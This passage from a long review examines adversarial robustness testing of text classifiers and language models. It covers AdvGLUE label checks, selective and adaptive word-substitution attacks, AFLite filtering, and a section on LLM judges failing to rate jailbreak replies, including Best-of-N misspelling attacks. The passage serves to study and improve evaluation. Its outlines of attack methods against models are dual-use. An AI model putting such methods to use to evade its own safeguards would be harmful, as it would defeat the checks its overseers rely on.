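| November 2023 (1106) | 18.9 | 0.450 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
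| January 2024 (0125) | 74.2 | 0.280 | 53.4 | 20.8 |

The November version is the least robust of the three by drop rate and the most robust by points lost, but neither ranking reflects its robustness. Random guessing would get about half of the reviews right, so misreading can't explain a score of 18.9% on ordinary reviews. Liu and colleagues inspected the replies and found that this version often didn't follow the required answer format. A model that replies with a sentence of commentary gets no credit, even if it understood the review.

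The same problem seems to affect many of the Llama and Qwen results. On SST-2 without worked examples, all 13 Llama versions and the seven smaller Qwen versions (up to 32 billion parameters) scored higher on AdvGLUE's reviews than on ordinary ones. Qwen3-8B has a drop rate of −0.552, so its accuracy on the altered reviews was 1.552 times its clean accuracy. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, its clean accuracy was at most 1/1.552, or 64%, on a task where the best leaderboard entry scores 96%. Llama-3-70B-instruct has the most extreme drop rate, −6.336, on QNLI with all three parts of the prompt adversarial. By the same calculation, its clean accuracy was at most 14% on a yes-or-no task.

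The test procedure is a likely cause. Liu and colleagues limited each classification reply to a single token, which is a word or a piece of one. They note that Llama splits one of QNLI's two labels, "not_entailment", into five tokens. Llama therefore could not write that label in full, even if it understood the question perfectly.

On RTE, many of the models appear to have given the same answer to every question. In the tests with worked examples, all seven versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a drop rate of exactly 0.197, and 11 of the 13 Llama versions have exactly −0.246. Models of such different ability would be unlikely to agree to three decimal places if their answers depended on the text. A fixed answer can produce a nonzero drop rate if the share of questions with that answer differs between the ordinary and altered sets. For example, if "yes" is correct for 50% of the ordinary questions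 and 40% of the altered ones, a model that always answers "yes" has a drop rate of 0.2, and one that always answers "no" has −0.2. The other results fit this explanation, since making the task description adversarial while leaving the rest of the prompt clean left the RTE accuracy of nearly all these models exactly the same.

The study's general conclusion may still be true, but its classification scores for Llama and Qwen are poor evidence for it. Its strongest evidence is the SST-2 comparison among OpenAI's models, though even that comparison has to exclude the November 2023 version. Counting unusable replies separately, as *DecodingTrust* did, would have exposed the problem.

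Liu and colleagues also repeated some of the tests every week from January 2024. On February 16, OpenAI switched the model behind the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June version to the January one. Clean accuracy then fell on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI and rose on QQP. A robustness score for a hosted model can therefore go out of date without any change in the model's name.

### Alterations that hurt one model and spare others

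If a stored example exploits a quirk of the model it was made against, other models should handle it well. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) looked for alterations that would fool one model but not others. They used 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and three open models of similar size: Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

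They first ran BAE, an ordinary word-substitution attack, on each of the three models in turn and tested the other two on the altered questions. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model under attack | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12 | −6 | −5 |
| Qwen2-7B | −8 | −22 | −9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6 | −5 | −16 |

In each row of Dubrovsky and colleagues' table, the other models lost at most half as much as the model under attack. The researchers write that such gaps rarely exceeded five points on average, but every gap in the table is larger, including those for a second attack that changes individual characters. When Qwen2 was attacked, it fell from first place to second, behind Llama.

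They then required the search to accept a change only if the model under attack answered incorrectly and the other two answered correctly. With this rule, BAE lowered Mistral's score by 13 points, while Qwen2's score stayed the same and Llama's rose by two.

People often disagree with the stored labels on BAE's output, so some of the altered questions may have had a different correct answer. Such questions should lower all three models' scores, but two of the models kept giving the original answer. Bad edits therefore probably don't explain most of the gap.

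The experiment shows that models of the same size and period can have different weak points, which an attacker can find with small changes of wording. AdvGLUE included only examples that fooled all of its surrogate models, to try to exclude those that exploit a single model's weak points. But the surrogates all belonged to the BERT family, so this filter would also keep examples that exploit quirks shared by the whole family.

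Xu and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction by making adversarial examples with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and giving them to BERT-type models. These models erred on some of the examples, but less often than GPT-3.5 did on its own examples. Xu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on each task made the BERT-type models more robust, but the result doesn't establish this. Examples made against GPT-3.5 would probably fool GPT-3.5 most often even if the BERT-type models were no more robust in general.

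### AdvGLUE as a test in 2025

AdvGLUE was still being used to test new models in April 2025, when Deniz and colleagues reported that they had examined over 50 models with their testing platform, which includes it. They singled out ChatGPT-4's trouble with the MNLI-based examples as a vulnerability. Their overview describes AdvGLUE as a set of "jailbreak prompts", which could mislead a reader who wants to know whether a model resists misuse. The examples are film reviews, question pairs and inference problems, and none contains a request for forbidden content.

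The platform uses 576 of AdvGLUE's practice examples, the same number that ChatGPT answered in February 2023 (148 + 78 + 121 + 148 + 81), so its scores can be compared with ChatGPT's average accuracy of 70.1% over the five tasks. But neither study tested the unaltered sentences, so a higher score could reflect better reading in general rather than more robustness.

### Three explanations for a high score

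When a later model does well on an old test set, there are at least three possible reasons:

- The model is robust to this kind of alteration.
- The examples exploit quirks of BERT and its relatives that the later model doesn't share.
- The model saw the test items, or the sentences behind them, during training.

The researchers who ran these tests worried about the third possibility. Wang and colleagues warned in the ChatGPT study that the model's training data might contain all of GLUE. Liu and colleagues thought overlap with their test data was unlikely, but acknowledged that OpenAI and Meta haven't published their training data.

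AdvGLUE allows a partial check for memorisation, because its practice examples are public and its test set is hidden. A model that had memorised the public examples should do better on them than on the hidden ones. ChatGPT averaged 70.1% on the public examples, and in *DecodingTrust* GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, averaged 70.2% on the same five tasks in the hidden set. The two studies used different prompts and slightly different dates, but the similar scores give no sign that GPT-3.5 had memorised the altered texts. ChatGPT also got about 40% of the public film reviews wrong, which would be unlikely if it had memorised the whole public set.

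This check can't detect leakage from the original, unaltered sentences. AdvGLUE consists of altered sentences from GLUE's development sets, whose answers have been online since 2018. A model that has memorised a review's label may label the altered version correctly for that reason. Hiding AdvGLUE's test set doesn't prevent this, because its sentences come from the same source.

The second explanation has more support. Dubrovsky and colleagues showed that model-specific weak points exist, and GPT-4 made more errors on word-level examples made against newer surrogate models than on those in AdvGLUE, although nobody had checked the labels of the newer examples by hand. But typos had little effect on GPT-4, which is some evidence of real robustness. BERT's quirks are unlikely to fully explain that result, because a typo damages the text for any reader.

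Two experiments on the same new sentences could separate the three explanations. Researchers would collect sentences written after the model under test finished training and have people label them. They would then make two altered sets from these sentences, one by attacking BERT and one by attacking the model under test, with the same changes allowed in both attacks. People would check that the original labels still hold in both sets.

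| Reason for the high score on the old set | Errors on new examples made against BERT | Errors under a direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| The model is robust | few | few |
| The old examples fit BERT's quirks | few | many |
| The model saw the old items in training | many | many |

More than one of these reasons can apply, and the results would then fall somewhere between these rows. Few errors under a direct attack would be evidence of robustness only if the attack was strong. Researchers would also have to test the unaltered sentences and count unusable replies separately. Otherwise, a model like the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 would make many errors in both columns and look as though it had memorised the old test.

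## How choosing examples by a model's failures affects labels and rankings

Nearly every test described so far keeps only the examples that a model gets wrong. This selection raises the share of mislabeled examples, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose an attack proposes 1,000 rewrites, of which 100 are invalid because they change the correct answer (all numbers are invented). The surrogate answers 10% of the 900 valid rewrites incorrectly and 90% of the 100 invalid ones correctly. Because the attack compares these answers with the original labels, it saves 90 examples of each kind, so half of the saved examples have wrong labels. With a better surrogate, which answers 5% of the valid rewrites incorrectly and 95% of the invalid ones correctly, the attack would save 45 valid examples and 95 invalid ones. More accurate surrogates therefore tend to increase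 the share of wrong labels, unless people check the labels.

### What AdvGLUE's filters removed

Wang and colleagues had people check AdvGLUE. Before filtering, the attacks fooled the surrogates on an average of 63.48% of the SST-2 sentences that the surrogates had first classified correctly. The rate was 6.47% counting only the examples that survived the filters. On QQP, the rate fell from 42.28% to 1.99%.

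The abstract of *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) says that around 90% of generated examples either change the meaning or mislead human annotators. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) applies this figure to attack methods in general. But most of the discarded examples were never shown to a human reader. The table shows what happened to every 100 word-level alterations that had fooled a surrogate model.

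| Task | Failed to fool the other surrogates | Changed too many words | Annotators disagreed with each other | Annotators agreed on a different label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |

The two automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of the alterations, and the annotators removed only 10% to 14%. An example can fail an automatic filter and still be valid. A valid rewrite may fool one model and not another, and a single typo in a six-word sentence changes 17% of the words, which is over the 15% limit.

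The annotators read only the examples that passed the automatic filters, so their 10% to 14% isn't the rate of invalid examples either. They rejected between 53% (on SST-2) and 71% (on MNLI) of the examples they read. The transfer filter probably raised that share, since a rewrite that changes the correct answer should fool all three surrogates and so pass. Nobody read the examples the filters removed, so the rate of invalid examples in the attacks' whole output is unknown.

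Some of the rejections also had nothing to do with the attacks. When Wang and colleagues tested their qualified workers on 100 ordinary examples from each task, the majority vote differed from GLUE's label on 5% of SST-2 examples and 15% of MNLI examples.

The failed transfers are evidence about models rather than labels. Between 41% and 64% of the alterations that fooled one surrogate did not fool both of the others, although all three belonged to the BERT family and were trained on the same task data. Much of what a word-level attack finds is therefore specific to one trained model. Transfer between any two surrogates must have been somewhat better than these figures suggest, because an alteration that fooled only one of the others counted as a failure.

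### Changed meanings and changed labels

Estimates of how often attacks spoil a text vary partly because researchers ask people different questions. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) combined several attack methods and checked by hand whether each text had kept its meaning. Only 11% had. One rewrite turned a professional athlete into a professional maid, and another said something had a soundtrack when the original said it had none. The texts scored much higher on the automatic similarity measure, which splits a long text into sentences and averages their scores, so one ruined sentence barely lowers the result.

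However, changing a text's meaning doesn't always change its label. An unfavourable review of a film about an athlete is still unfavourable if an attack replaces "athlete" with "maid". For *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on sentiment and toxicity classifiers, researchers therefore checked only the label. Five workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts on a five-point scale, and the label counted as preserved if the median rating fell on the correct side of the midpoint.

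People's judgments also depend on how the question is worded. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* reports that people who rate the similarity of two sentences tend to call them similar if they share many words, even when they mean different things. The study instead asked people whether the changes preserved the original meaning. For a classification test, having people label the altered text, as AdvGLUE's annotators did, is more direct than asking either question.

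### Labels that passed the vote

Wang and colleagues report a "human accuracy" of 85% to 92% on the filtered examples, depending on the task. They calculated it by picking one annotator's answer at random for each example and comparing it with the majority's. But each example needed at least four votes out of five to stay in the set, so this accuracy was bound to be around 80% or higher. It is therefore weak evidence of how well people would do on altered texts not selected for agreement.

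The figure does give a rough idea of how many votes were unanimous. A randomly chosen annotator matches the majority every time on a unanimous example and 80% of the time on an example with one dissenter. If u is the share of unanimous examples, then

human accuracy ≈ u + 0.8 × (1 − u)

QNLI's 85% implies that only about a quarter of its filtered examples were unanimous. For RTE, with 92%, the share is about 60%.

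Even with these votes, some labels look wrong. Wang and colleagues print four different QQP examples in their paper, and the dataset's label is clearly correct for only two of them.

| Altered question | Other question | Stored label | Does the label hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which strangers have "infected" your life the most (originally "influenced") | Asks which strangers have had the greatest influence on your life | duplicate | Doubtful |
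| "You can learn MMA at 24?" (originally asked about age 26) | "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?" | not duplicate | No |
| Asks about getting fat on the "torso" (originally "chest") and how to get fit | Asks why the writer is getting skinny instead of losing body fat | not duplicate | Yes |
| "Is Alfred Kennedy an analyst?" | "Is Alfred Kennedy becoming an analyst?" | not duplicate | Yes |

A generous reader may see "infected" as a slip for "influenced", but taken literally, it changes the question. The second example, about learning mixed martial arts, is mislabelled because the rewrite changed the age and the two questions now match. All three surrogates correctly classified them as duplicates, but AdvGLUE counts that answer as an error. Four examples chosen as illustrations can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they show that some wrong labels passed the filters.

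Changing words in QQP questions is especially likely to make their labels wrong. Two questions are duplicates only if they ask for the same thing, so one badly chosen word can stop them from being duplicates. Turning two different questions into duplicates usually takes a lucky change, such as the one from 26 to 24. A word-swapping attack should therefore produce more wrong labels among pairs that started as duplicates.

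### The unchecked labels of AdvGLUE++

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang and colleagues mention the human validation behind AdvGLUE but describe none for AdvGLUE++. Their appendix on how they built AdvGLUE++ lists the five attacks and the number of texts for each task. In their data sheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, they answer the questions about collection and labelling by referring readers to the paper and the project's website.

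The score that most needs a label check is GPT-4's 23.14% on the QQP texts made against Alpaca. Could wrong labels explain it? If w is the share of wrong labels, a the model's real accuracy on correctly labelled pairs and b its real accuracy on mislabelled ones, then on a task with two answers

reported score = a × (1 − w) + (1 − b) × w

GPT-4 got 91.87% of the ordinary QQP pairs right but scored 23.14% on the altered Alpaca pairs. If its true accuracy were the same on both, 82% of the stored labels for the altered pairs would have to be wrong, which would be an extraordinarily high error rate. AdvGLUE's annotators agreed on a label different from the stored one for about 31% of the word-level QQP alterations they read. If the same share of the Alpaca labels were wrong, and GPT-4 was as accurate on those mislabelled pairs as on ordinary ones, it would have got only about 30% of the correctly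 labelled pairs right.

Wrong labels and a real weakness probably each explain part of the low score. The proportions are uncertain because AdvGLUE's annotators saw a differently filtered set of texts. Having people label a few hundred of the Alpaca pairs would give a much better estimate.

The problem also affects later users of the set. QCRI's *QQP*, the documentation for one test on its platform, describes the score as a measure of a model's ability to recognise equivalent questions. But the platform uses the original labels, so a model loses points when a rewrite has changed the question and the model's answer correctly reflects the change.

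### How wrong labels reorder models

Wrong labels lower the scores of good models and can also rank a worse model first. Suppose two models are tested on 100 altered texts from a task with two possible answers, and 20 of the texts have wrong labels. Model A answers correctly on 90% of the texts. Model B is unaffected by the altered words, and 80% of the time it gives the answer that was right for the original text, whether or not that answer is still right.

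| | Careful model | Inattentive model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label on the 80 correctly labelled texts | 72 | 64 |
| Matches the label on the 20 mislabelled texts | 2 | 16 |
| Reported score | 74 | 80 |
| Texts really answered correctly | 90 | 68 |

The model that is less sensitive to wording scores six points higher, although it answered 22 fewer texts correctly by their true labels. Many wrong labels in a test can therefore make insensitivity to wording look like robustness.

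### Filtering a dataset with 18 different models

Selecting by failure can disturb a ranking even when nobody alters a text. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, showed this by choosing hard subsets of ordinary test sets. They used an existing algorithm called AFLite, which removes the examples that a given model finds easy. They refer to this model as the adversary, and it plays much the same part as a surrogate. Their version works as follows:

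1. Train the adversary briefly on the task and use it to turn every text into a list of numbers, called a representation.
2. Split the training examples at random, train a simple classifier on the representations of one part, and have it predict the labels of the other part and of all the test examples. Repeat this with many random splits.
3. For each example, calculate the share of these classifiers that predicted its label correctly.
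4. Remove the examples for which this share reaches a set threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the examples that remain, using the same representations, until a round removes too few training examples to be worth continuing.

The test examples never help to train the simple classifiers. The ones left at the end form the hard subset.

Phang and colleagues ran the procedure with 18 models as adversaries, from a tiny BERT-like model to the largest versions of DeBERTa. They filtered the test examples of MNLI and SNLI, which test inference between sentences, and of Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which ask multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They then tested all 18 models on every filtered subset. They used separate training runs for the adversaries and the tested models, and averaged the results over several runs of each.

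Filtering examples with a stronger adversary model generally left a subset that was harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the subset left by the strongest DeBERTa model. Random guessing would score about 33%.

The models' ranking changed with the adversary. On MNLI and SNLI, stronger adversaries severely distorted the ranking. On the two multiple-choice datasets, the exact order also varied, but the models that did best on the full test still tended to rank higher.

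Phang and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for much of this instability. If a filter leaves only very hard examples, all models score close to chance, and small random differences decide their ranks. On MNLI and SNLI, the scores did fall between about 35% and 45%. With 18 models spread over ten points, neighbours would be about 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 examples remained, the 95% margin of error on each score would be about 3 points, so many of the ranks would be close to arbitrary. Under this explanation, the filter doesn't favour particular models, but the ranking is still no more useful.

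Noise can't explain another of their results. When a model was tested on a subset filtered with the same pre-trained model, it fell several places in the ranking in almost every case, apart from the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. No model rose, though random scrambling would have moved some of them up. The tested copy and the adversary shared only their pre-training and some of their task data, so separately trained copies of a model can evidently share its weak points.

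### RoBERTa's place on AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE may penalize RoBERTa in a similar way, because two of its three surrogates were based on RoBERTa. The examples with irrelevant additions, such as web links, serve as a comparison because they didn't have to fool any surrogate. The table shows how many percentage points four other models scored above or below the retrained RoBERTa, calculated from AdvGLUE's published results for each type of attack.

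| Model | Examples that had to fool the surrogates | Irrelevant additions |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | +5.2 | +0.3 |
| ALBERT | +11.8 | +7.3 |
| DeBERTa | +10.5 | +5.3 |
| ELECTRA | −9.5 | −8.6 |

T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa each lead RoBERTa by about five points more on the examples chosen for RoBERTa's failures than on the other examples. This is roughly what we would expect if the selection penalized RoBERTa for being the surrogate. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups also contain different kinds of change and QQP has no examples with irrelevant additions. Such a penalty also doesn't explain ELECTRA's low score, which is below RoBERTa's by a similar amount in both groups.

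### Examples on which people disagree

Phang and colleagues could also check the labels, because MNLI and SNLI include five annotators' individual answers. Annotators mostly agreed on the examples that AFLite removed in its first round, whichever adversary Phang and colleagues used. They agreed less on the examples it kept, and agreement fell further as the adversary got stronger.

One would expect that pattern if better models increasingly fail only where the label is questionable. Phang and colleagues are more cautious, because they can't tell whether the low-agreement examples are difficult, truly ambiguous or mislabelled. Earlier research had found that people sometimes disagree about such examples for good reasons, so discarding all of them would lose information. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more answers for each example and testing whether a model can predict how people's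 answers divide. Marking a model wrong because it disagrees with a three-to-two majority makes little sense when two of the five people gave the same answer as the model.

They also considered filtering with several adversaries at once. This might reduce the penalty for any one model, but it wouldn't remove the surplus of disputed examples, which appeared with every adversary. AdvGLUE's four-vote rule addresses that surplus for the examples it was applied to. AdvGLUE++ has no described safeguard against either problem.

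### Questions written to fool a model

Phang and colleagues found similar signs in two datasets that people had written to fool particular models. For ANLI, they tested models trained only on MNLI and SNLI. About half of them scored no better than chance on the first round, which was written to fool BERT. On the second and third rounds, written to fool RoBERTa, most models scored at chance and only the largest DeBERTas did better. The large RoBERTa, which the writers had targeted, did worst, scoring markedly below chance.

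AdversarialQA allows a cleaner comparison because its questions about short passages come in three separate collections, written to fool BiDAF (an older network), BERT and RoBERTa respectively. Models generally did worse on the questions written to fool stronger models, though nearly all still scored well above chance.

BERT and RoBERTa were the only models that the human writers targeted and that Phang and colleagues also tested, so they draw no firm conclusion about human-written sets. Nearly all the models they tested were BERT-type classifiers. They didn't test T5 or GPT-3, and the size of the penalty for large generative models remains unmeasured. They advise testing a wide range of models and not judging a set's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it.

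### A new label check for every model

An adaptive attack also selects examples by the model's failures, and it selects different examples for each target model. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) list invalid adversarial samples as one of the flaws in current robustness testing. Checking the labels once doesn't solve this problem for adaptive attacks, because the share of invalid examples depends on the target model.

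If the two surrogates in the opening example are treated as targets, the first makes 180 apparent errors and the second 140, so the second looks slightly more robust. Removing the invalid rewrites leaves 90 and 45 errors, so the second model makes half as many real errors as the first. Applying the first model's 50% validity rate to the second would give an estimate of 70 real errors instead of 45.

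Testers can correct for this by checking a random sample of the apparent successes. A sample of 200 gives the share of invalid ones to within about seven percentage points. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* used ten judgements for each pair of texts, at six cents per judgement, so a sample of 200 would cost $120 per model. *TCAB* sampled only 30 texts for each combination of attack, target model and dataset, which is enough for an overall average but leaves a margin of error of up to 18 points for any one combination.

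Having people check a sample of rewrites corrects the count of successes but not the search that produced them. An attack usually stops once the prediction changes. If it stopped at an invalid rewrite, it might have found a valid one by continuing, so counting the model as robust on that text may overstate its robustness. To find out, the tester would have to reject the invalid rewrite and let the attack resume, which requires human judgement during the search as well as after it.

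### When another model judges the answer

Most jailbreak researchers use another language model, known as a judge, to decide whether a reply is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with people.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and ran five kinds of attack on four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. People rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The ratings measured the model's willingness to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful.

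Four other judges then rated the replies. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, they did little better than guessing. HarmBench's own judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests and on 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for calling a reply harmful didn't help much. On Llama's replies, another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%.

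For these results, the researchers saved effort by showing people only the replies that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Every harmless reply in the set was therefore one of StrongREJECT's mistakes, and the set left out obvious refusals. If the judges make similar mistakes, their accuracy on this set will be far below their accuracy on everything a model writes. The "coin flip" describes their performance on flagged replies, which is still important because attack success rates are calculated from flagged replies.

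The paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies among those flagged, but gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts must be closer to the truth, because the paper also reports that the number of replies falls with each level from 1 to 5. The top three levels can therefore hold at most 60% of the replies, which is too few for 78% to be harmful. By the counts, about four in five flagged replies were harmless.

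False alarms affect some attacks much more than others. In this study, Best-of-N sent a model up to 10,000 randomly misspelt versions of a request and counted as successful if the judge flagged any reply. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000 would almost certainly raise at least one false alarm in 10,000 independent tries. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful.

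That correction applies when a tester stops at the first flagged reply. If a judge flags ten replies to the same request, and each has an independent 20% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request. The gain will be smaller if the judge keeps making the same mistake on a request.

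Adding more judges has limited benefit because judges often share errors, which a majority vote then repeats. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When all the other judges had misjudged a reply, the remaining one was usually wrong too.

The researchers also offer an easier benchmark, ReliableBench, consisting of the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy is 70% on these requests and 57% on all requests (or 53%, according to a caption in the same paper). Some of that gain comes from choosing the requests by the same accuracy measure that the researchers then report. A model could do well on ReliableBench while complying with the kinds of harmful request that judges are worst at recognising.

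## How far fixed and adaptive scores differ on the same model

Few researchers have given the same text classifier both fixed and adaptive tests. Sourati and colleagues did so with five attacks on three datasets. In the most extreme case, a model correctly classified 88% of the stored examples from one attack, but the same attack succeeded every time when run directly against that model.

### The same attacks in two settings

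Sourati and colleagues studied whether prototype-based networks are harder to fool than ordinary classifiers. An ordinary classifier computes label scores directly from its internal representation of a text. A prototype-based network first measures the distances between that representation and learned reference points, called prototypes, then uses those distances to pick the label. Because each prototype is close to typical training texts, changing a word or two should not change a text's label.

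They built both versions from BERT, ELECTRA and BART, three language models that had learned by repairing damaged text. The classifiers sorted film reviews (IMDB, two labels), news items (AG News, four topics) and encyclopaedia articles (DBPedia, nine categories). For the direct test, they ran TextFooler, TextBugger, BAE, PWWS (another synonym-swapping method) and DeepWordBug (which introduces typos) against each classifier. For the fixed test, they ran the same five attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and kept the texts on which all three failed.

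To compare a direct attack with the stored examples, multiply the model's clean accuracy by the share of texts that survived the attack, which gives its accuracy under attack. Ordinary ELECTRA classified 90.6% of the unaltered DBPedia articles correctly, and TextFooler succeeded on 75.3% of those, which leaves 90.6 × (1 − 0.753) = 22.4%. The table gives accuracy in percent for TextFooler.

| Model | DBPedia, unaltered | DBPedia, stored | DBPedia, direct | IMDB, unaltered | IMDB, stored | IMDB, direct |
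|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 91.4 | 71.3 | 25.7 | 97.5 | 87.6 | 0.0 |
| BART with prototypes | 92.2 | 74.8 | 50.2 | 97.3 | 90.4 | 26.2 |
| BERT | 90.9 | 82.0 | 35.2 | 95.6 | 85.9 | 0.1 |
| BERT with prototypes | 90.4 | 85.8 | 53.3 | 95.3 | 86.5 | 19.3 |
| ELECTRA | 90.6 | 84.4 | 22.4 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 0.7 |
| ELECTRA with prototypes | 90.9 | 85.8 | 58.5 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 21.1 |

For the film reviews, the ordinary models' accuracy is between 86% and 96% on the fixed set and below 1% under direct attack. Prototypes raise accuracy by 19 to 26 points under attack but by at most three points on the fixed set, so the fixed set hardly shows the improvement.

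The gap isn't always this large, and a model can even score higher under direct attack than on stored examples. Ordinary BERT correctly classified 47.8% of the stored AG News examples made with BAE, but its accuracy under a direct BAE attack was about 77%. The ordinary models did better under direct attack in six of the 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, and five of those six involved BAE.

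The stored set can be the harder test because it contains only texts that had already fooled three models, while the direct attack tries texts of all kinds. Wrong labels probably make the stored set harder still, since people often disagree with the stored labels on BAE's output. Sourati and colleagues used only an automatic similarity measure, which averaged 0.97 out of 1, to check that the meaning survived. To measure the gap exactly, they would have had to attack each classifier on the texts in the stored set.

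### Whether the ranking changes

Inflated scores would still be useful for picking the most robust model if they ranked the models correctly. On AG News and IMDB, they largely did. In all ten combinations of dataset and attack, the ordinary model with the best score on the stored examples was also the hardest to attack directly (BART on AG News, ELECTRA on IMDB). On DBPedia, the best model differed between the two tests for all five attacks. With TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, ELECTRA ranked first of the three models on the stored examples and last under direct attack.

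Fixed and adaptive tests can also give different results on whether a change to a model helps. Sourati and colleagues trained prototype networks with many combinations of settings, such as the number of prototypes and how tightly texts cluster around them. With the best settings, the prototype networks beat the ordinary model in all 45 comparisons where each model was attacked directly, and in 45 of 48 on stored examples (the extra three use AdvGLUE's film reviews). But the researchers picked those settings for their robustness scores, which gave the prototype networks many chances to beat a single ordinary model.

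Averaging over all the settings removes that advantage, and the two tests then give opposite results. Under direct attack, classifiers with prototypes still did better than those without in 44 of 45 comparisons and tied in the other. On the stored examples, they did at least as well in only 15 of 48. Someone with only the stored examples would have concluded that adding prototypes usually makes a classifier less robust.

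A similar problem affects training on adversarial examples. In the same study, ordinary models trained this way beat the prototype networks on 71% of the stored sets, but the researchers did not attack them directly. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) attacked a BERT and a RoBERTa on film reviews, saved the resulting examples as a fixed set, and then tested adversarially trained copies of the models on both that set and fresh attacks. It found the usual form of adversarial training ineffective against the fresh attacks. The high scores on stored sets in Sourati and colleagues' experiment may therefore reflect training on similar examples.

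Sourati and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 on the stored texts and concluded that prototype networks are more robust than either. The figures for GPT-4o on the news items don't support this. GPT-4o got 71.4% of the unaltered items right, far fewer than the fine-tuned classifiers, but it scored higher than 71.4% on four of the five stored sets of altered items. Its low score seems to come from difficulty with the task rather than from the alterations.

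### Direct attacks on older and newer classifiers

Later models usually do better on examples made against BERT. If they were also harder to attack directly, old fixed sets would at least show correctly that robustness had improved. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, tested whether later models are harder to attack, using BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation. They fine-tuned BERT and two sizes of Google's Gemma, a generative language model, and trained a much smaller network, a BiLSTM, from scratch. They ran eight attacks on about 400 texts for each of four tasks.

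BODEGA gives each text a score of zero if the model's decision stays the same. If the decision changes, the score is the similarity in meaning between the original and altered texts multiplied by their similarity in spelling, both between 0 and 1, so an attack scores well only if it changes the decision with small edits. The table shows the highest average score any attack reached, and lower numbers mean a more robust model. The first four columns cover misleading texts that the model had correctly flagged. The last two count any change of decision, even from wrong to right.

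| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | BERT, any change | Gemma 7B, any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Przybyła and colleagues conclude from their results on flagged texts that modern large models are often more vulnerable than BERT, except on partisan news. Their abstract reports that attacks are up to 27% more successful on Gemma, which is the relative difference between 0.41 and 0.52 on fact checking. But when any change of decision counts, Gemma 7B is more robust than BERT on two tasks and about as robust on a third. The results support a weaker conclusion, that a newer and larger classifier is not reliably harder to attack. Even this is a reason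 not to read a rising score on an old fixed set as growing robustness.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, attacked 20 classifiers shared on Hugging Face. Averaged across six attacks, the success rate ranged from 30% to 78% depending on the classifier, with an overall mean of 52.7%. The study had no fixed test to compare these rates with. The range is also hard to interpret because the researchers used the same English reviews for every classifier, including one built to detect suicidal language and another for Japanese text, whose errors may have little to do with the attack.

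They also tested whether texts that fooled one classifier would fool a fine-tuned version of it. About three-quarters did (the paper gives 71.3% in one place and 78.57% in another). Stored examples evidently remain fairly effective against a model fine-tuned from the one they were made to fool.

### Current language models as classifiers

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B while the models classified spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political statements. They compared PromptAttack, which Xu and colleagues had used against GPT-3.5, with two methods of their own that rewrite a text over up to eight rounds. Dynamic Deceptor analyzes why the target chose its label and writes new instructions for each text. Static Deceptor uses the same instructions throughout, but it isn't a fixed test because the attacker gets feedback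 after each attempt on whether the target gave the wrong label. The table shows success rates against GPT-4o in percent, counting only texts it had classified correctly before the attack.

| Task | PromptAttack | Static Deceptor | Dynamic Deceptor |
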